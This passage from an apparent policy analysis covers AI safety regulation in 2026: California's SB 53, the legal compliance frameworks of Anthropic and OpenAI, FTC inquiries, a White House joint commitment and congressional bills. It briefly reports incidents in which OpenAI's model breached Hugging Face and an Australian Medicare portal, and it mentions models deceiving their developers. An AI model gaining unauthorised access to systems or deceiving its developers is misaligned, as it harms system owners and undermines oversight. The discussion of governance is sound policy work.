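If it promises to test "at appropriate intervals", its exposure is close to zero, even if its staff test just as often.

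SB 53 also makes it riskier for a company to admit that it broke its own framework. If the law had covered the testing deadline that Anthropic missed by three days in its first year under the RSP, the company's admission would have been evidence of a violation. The law excuses good-faith mistakes in what a company says about its compliance, but not the breach itself. The attorney general could choose to ignore such a short delay, or a court could set a tiny penalty, but SB 53 gives companies no protection comparable to what pilots get when they report their own mistakes to NASA.

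The $1 million fine alone is a weak incentive, since it is less than 18 hours' revenue for even the smallest company the law covers. A company's lawyers may worry more about the publicity, or about a customer using the finding in a separate lawsuit. Some companies became vaguer without this pressure. Google DeepMind dropped the "2x" from its research threshold on September 22, 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, though lawmakers had already passed it.

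### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document for regulators and kept their older policies as voluntary ones. Anthropic was first, revealing its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said the RSP would remain its "voluntary safety policy" and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

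In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later, it openly dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53 probably could not have stopped it from doing so quietly, because the commitment was in the RSP. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's rewriting of the RSP exposes a kind of failure that current laws cannot address.

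OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe. Many of its definitions closely match those in the Preparedness Framework, so comparing the two is a better test of whether enforceable promises are vaguer.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| **Most dangerous level of cyber ability** | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack | Almost the same definition |
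| **What happens at that level** | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards of a Critical standard | OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
| **Competitors** | OpenAI may lower its requirements under four conditions | No such clause |
| **Outside testers** | Used if a model warrants it and testing is "available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" outside input |

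OpenAI described dangerous abilities about as precisely in the legal document, but was much less precise about its own duties. It writes only that it may approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies a limit without specifying it, and it does not tie a halt in development to any particular level. The document has no clause about competitors, but this makes little difference because OpenAI can take them into account when it decides what risk is acceptable.

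Similarly, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, but it does not promise to do so again. For harmful manipulation, the document has no table of levels like the ones for other risks, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

The promises about procedure are firmer. OpenAI will assess the document at least every 12 months, show material updates to a board committee, and publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. It will decide every six months whether the risk report for its most capable models needs updating. When it accepts a risk, it will record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Staff could learn a lot from this record because it lists in advance what would prove them wrong.

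So OpenAI's commitments were only as precise as the law required. This is consistent with companies avoiding enforceable promises they don't have to make, but also with lawyers writing the shortest document that satisfied each legal requirement. OpenAI's legal department oversees the updates, although safety staff can propose them.

One pair of documents is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have written if the state could not enforce it. Anthropic's announcement lists only the topics its compliance document covers, so it is little help in judging how firm the promises are. The AI Office may have better evidence, because OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of its framework under the European code. If the full version contains precise duties that the summary leaves out, OpenAI was willing to make firm promises to a regulator but not in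 public.

There is also a reasonable argument for having two documents. A company can meet the legal minimum in one and try out ambitious rules in the other without risking a fine each time an experiment fails. But readers may give the company credit for the ambitious rules even though the state can enforce only the first document.

A court may not fully accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP and the Preparedness Framework could fit that description. OpenAI's legal document also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company makes deployment decisions. Even if a court accepted the separation, SB 53 would still forbid a developer from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic said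 it had followed the RSP while knowing it had not, it could be liable for the false statement, though not for breaking the policy.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 by early December 2026. The best-known accusation arose from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February the Midas Project said that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which the company denied. In May OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the company's framework under the law. No evidence connects this change to the accusation, but anyone making the same accusation today would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework still counted as OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

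In another case, private plaintiffs sued OpenAI over its model's breach of Hugging Face. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the proposed class action relies on a law against unauthorised computer access and also cites SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the plaintiffs need the computer access law to win.

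Many of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 may not have triggered SB 53's reporting rule. A company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal had minor direct effects and would probably fall outside the definition. Even if it were covered, a report to California would not have informed the Australian government.

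The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, may be able to hold companies to their voluntary policies more easily. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

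The published accounts do not mention the companies' safety frameworks by name. The frameworks describe safeguards, so they could well be among the documents the FTC wants, but this doesn't mean the agency is investigating whether the companies followed them. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it would normally have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. A company might respond that few of its customers had read its framework.

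The FTC's record on privacy suggests how it could treat a revised safety framework. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy. The FTC objected to the company applying the new policy to data it had already collected from people who had relied on the old promise. AI safety promises are harder to treat this way, because a company that weakens its rules for future models hasn't necessarily done anything to customers who relied on the old rules.

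The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. An AI company could likewise end up with duties it cannot revise alone. Such enforcement may also lead other companies to publish less about their safeguards, since the FTC's inquiry starts from what a company has told the public.

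### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page agreement with President Donald Trump. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls what appears to be the same document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

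The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including whether the models gain access to other computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

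The agreement mainly specifies who must check the controls. On this point it goes further than California's SB 53, which only requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors. The auditor must also consider whether the controls are working. The agreement does not set a framework's thresholds or specify how a company should revise them.

But the agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company could choose a friendly auditor or leave the agreement without penalty, just as it could end its own voluntary arrangements for outside review. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

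The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If the meetings grow into an industry standards body, that body could specify what frameworks contain, which the agreement does not, for example by defining a common test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. A shared test would make it harder for one company to change its measure just before a launch. The body's work would also carry some legal weight, because SB 53 requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". However, the companies would be writing the standard that the law refers to, and they could agree on one they all already meet.

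### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. States could keep stronger laws. None of the proposals is law, and Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

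Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would not dictate what companies put in their frameworks. A company could write a weak threshold and keep it, but the government could still block a model it found dangerous, whatever the company's policy said.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. It would also let companies write their own frameworks, but the regulator's requirements for approval would soon influence what they write. The Act would help with the pressure on assessors that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, because someone outside the company would make the final decision. However, the regulator would still depend on the company for much of its evidence.

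The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, comes closest to setting fixed requirements for companies. The government could require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Government evaluators would also work inside the companies, where they could see changes in practice that are never added to a published framework. Changelogs and 30-day justifications would not reveal those changes.

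As Transformer describes them, none of the proposals focuses on how a company revises its framework. Anthropic has asked Congress for a different kind of law that would require companies to publish a framework and forbid them to lie about following it, without trying "to lock in specific technical approaches". That would be close to a national version of SB 53 and would let companies change their thresholds.

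The federal proposals would depend less on the companies' own promises, but a regulator's rules can also go out of date. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Anthropic has revised its RSP much more often than once every 18 months. Congress would therefore have to let the regulator change technical requirements. It would also have to decide who can object when the regulator loosens them.
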